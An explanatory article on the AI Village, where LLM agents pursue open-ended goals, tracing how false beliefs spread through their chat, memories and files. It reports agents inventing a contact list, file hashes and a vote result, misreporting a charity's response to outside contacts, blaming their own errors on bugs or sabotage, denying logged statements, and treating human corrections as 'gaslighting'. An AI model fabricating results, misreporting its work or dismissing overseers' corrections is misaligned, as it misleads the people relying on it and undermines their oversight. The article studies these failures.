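In the AI Village, a public project run by the research group AI Digest, agents make errors in the course of their work, so none have to be planted. Since April 2025, AI Digest has given models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers a series of open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, and left them to work for days or weeks with little help.

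Each agent in the AI Village has its own Linux computer, internet access, email and a Google account for sharing documents, and the agents talk in a group chat. According to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), an agent receives a prompt with its memory file, the recent chat and its latest actions. It chooses one action, such as a click or a message, and then gets a new prompt with a screenshot of the result. After about 40 actions, the agent adds notes to its memory file and starts a new session. When the file gets too long, the agent shortens it. A false claim can therefore survive in the chat, in a shared file or in the agents' separate memories.

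The project started with four agents running for two hours each weekday. By 2026 it had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay by Kozobarich, an outside observer.

### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025, the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did most of the work. o3 was responsible for finding a venue and had already made up a budget and a phone.

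The fullest account is AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, a post by the organisers. o3 claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing names.

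Several people told them in the chat that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), the project's log, o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. (A Claude model writes the summaries in these logs, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

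Tekofsky, writing for the organisers in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time, about a sixth of the 48 hours that the agents ran for this goal.

The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, but it is unclear what persuaded them. An organiser told them that one agent had probably hallucinated some lost sign-ups and "then you all recorded it to your memory". His message was about responses to the sign-up form, so it may have concerned a related false belief rather than the list. In the log, the search comes before the agents gave up looking for a venue, but in the organisers' post it comes afterwards.

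Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had confirmed. Opus then opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses. Twenty-three people came to the event.

### What chat, memories and files each carried

The belief seems to have spread mostly through chat. Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", and according to the organisers' post, the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into their memories. Those memories then preserved the belief, because an agent could start a new session with a note about the list but no indication that o3 was its only source.

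Sonnet's file probably mattered less, since it contained no names. Its title may still have made the list look real, because an agent would expect to find an empty export if someone had lost the data. But the organisers don't describe any agent that first learned of the list from a document. Unlike the repeated entries in the conference example, the notes about the list were in four separate memories, which made their common origin harder to see.

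AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which documents played a larger part. The agents had long believed that only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes a software project as a website. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated this belief in 18 files of a handbook it wrote for the village, including a glossary entry and a crisis procedure. The next day, it learned that whoever created a project could turn the service on, and an organiser confirmed this. Opus 4.6 then turned on GitHub Pages for the handbook and spent several hours correcting the files. The handbook had presented a rumour as an official rule, but it also gave Opus 4.6 a definite set of pages to correct.

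In another case, an agent adopted a false claim despite having evidence against it. In 2025, the agents built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and emailed charities about it. Heifer International sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Opus had understood its own rejection correctly, but it recorded Sonnet's claim in the same memory file without noticing the conflict. Dozens of emails later, Opus was telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

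### Computers that seemed to be broken

When the agents competed to sell merchandise in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. It blamed the software and recorded the supposed bugs in its memory, which led it to expect more. Most were its own mistakes, according to an editor's note in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, but Gemini's terminal did have a real fault at one point.

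Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims made other agents doubt their own computers, though she doesn't say how many agents or how much time they lost. Unlike with the contact list, each agent could test this for itself. But a click that does nothing looks much the same whether the agent missed the button or the button is broken, so an agent that expects bugs can take its own mistakes as confirmation.

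The problem continued after that competition. In December 2025, agents wrote elaborate documentation of supposed computer bugs until an organiser told them that most were user error, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). According to the February 2026 log, nearly all the bugs that agents reported were their own errors, such as clicking on the wrong coordinates.

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had insisted for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes what happened after the organisers asked the other agents to help. Gemini sought to take down its firewall, but several agents urged it to run two harmless tests first, one that fetched a web page and one that simulated installing a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its claim.

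AI Village's *Saving Gemini* says the recovery took nine minutes, but it appears to have taken about an hour based on the times in the log. The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. But Gemini went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks, so it had stopped believing in an adversary without learning to suspect its own mistakes.

Fifteen agents joined the effort, more than it needed. Several typed into Gemini's terminal at the same time and garbled one another's commands. A single agent could have suggested both tests, but none seems to have done so until the organisers stepped in.

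### When one agent challenges another

Agents have also caught errors without an organiser's help. During the event project, people in the chat questioned o3's role as leader and encouraged the agents to hold a public vote. o3 made up a result in its own favour. Sonnet 3.7 looked at the actual votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered that it had invented a quotation from a reader and rewrote the draft using only quotations it had verified.

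However, evidence doesn't always settle a dispute. In March 2026, the agents built a computer game together while secretly rolling dice each day to decide who would be a saboteur. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without getting caught. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied it, and Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information, although it had been right.

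AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that agents in the same game reached a false consensus based on invented evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 suspected GPT-5, which had been quiet because of technical problems, and claimed to find a hidden "EGG" pattern in the spacing of GPT-5's code. The agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur, although they could all have examined the spacing themselves. The game gave them a reason to be suspicious, so neither episode shows how they would treat a colleague in ordinary work.

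### What summaries take away

Within a session, agents often catch false beliefs about their own work by checking their action logs, according to Kozobarich. But after several rounds of summarising, an agent's memory may contain only a conclusion, such as "I verified before reporting", with no record of what it verified or how.

The organisers suspect that this process also causes o3's placeholders to be treated as facts. When o3 lacked a piece of information, such as the name for a Twitter account, it often made up a plausible placeholder. The organisers found that o3 invented data and later treated it as real far more often than the other models did.

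The agents can now search the village's history by asking a question about a range of dates, which another model answers from the full chat transcript. A search could show that o3 was the first to mention a list, but not whether the list exists. Kozobarich also finds that agents rarely go back to the records they keep, so the search tool helps only if something prompts them to doubt a memory.

A case from August 2026 shows how an agent can lose track of its own actions. A viewer, floomf2653, describes it in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* and links to recordings of the sessions. Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and Opus 4.5 was passing messages between it and the site's users. Someone then broke into Opus 4.6's account. Another agent, GLM-5.2, began describing the requests for repayment as a coordinated "pressure campaign", and that description became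 part of the agents' memories.

The next day, Opus 4.5 found a message in which it had passed on one of those requests. It didn't remember sending the message, and the message contradicted the story the agents now shared, so it concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this, and three agents drafted a blog post about the impersonation. The recordings showed that Opus 4.5 had sent the message itself.

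People outside the group can correct such beliefs, but agents don't always accept the correction. Kozobarich describes a group of agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs showed only that they had searched for it. An agent later wrote in a history of the village that they had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", which presented the mistake to future readers as principled.

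### One agent or the whole village

The organisers have also run a few of the village's goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically "similarly effective to the whole village". She doesn't give the goals, models, number of runs or measure of success, so this is an informal judgement. If it is right, the village used several times as many agents for about the same result, but measuring how much of the extra work was wasted would require a comparison at equal computing budgets.

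The mix of models may matter as much as their number. Tekofsky suggests that the best agents might do better alone because weaker ones sometimes derail them. The organisers eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading hallucinated information and now usually put the strongest models in a separate chat room.

The group chat spread useful discoveries as well as false ones. When the agents competed to play as many video games as possible, some copied their rivals' choices and scored more than they would have alone. The organisers reran this goal too, without sharing through the group chat, and the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first.

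Newer models were also less prone to some of these errors. Tekofsky contrasts o3, which invented resources and abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, with GPT-5.2, which had done neither by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Sonnet 3.7, playing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 and making 18 museum exhibits to its 8. Those counts don't measure truthfulness, and the 2026 cases show that newer models can still adopt one another's false beliefs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also reports meaningful improvement in the late-2025 models, but lists persistent hallucination and unproductive loops among the village's limitations.

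Tekofsky calls the village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen but not how often. The village usually runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell whether a fresh Gemini would also come to distrust its computer. The published cases aren't a random sample. A false claim that misleads four agents for four days makes a better story than one another agent corrects in a minute, so successful checks are probably under-reported. The organisers have opened the full logs to researchers, who could count both the errors that spread and those that other agents caught.
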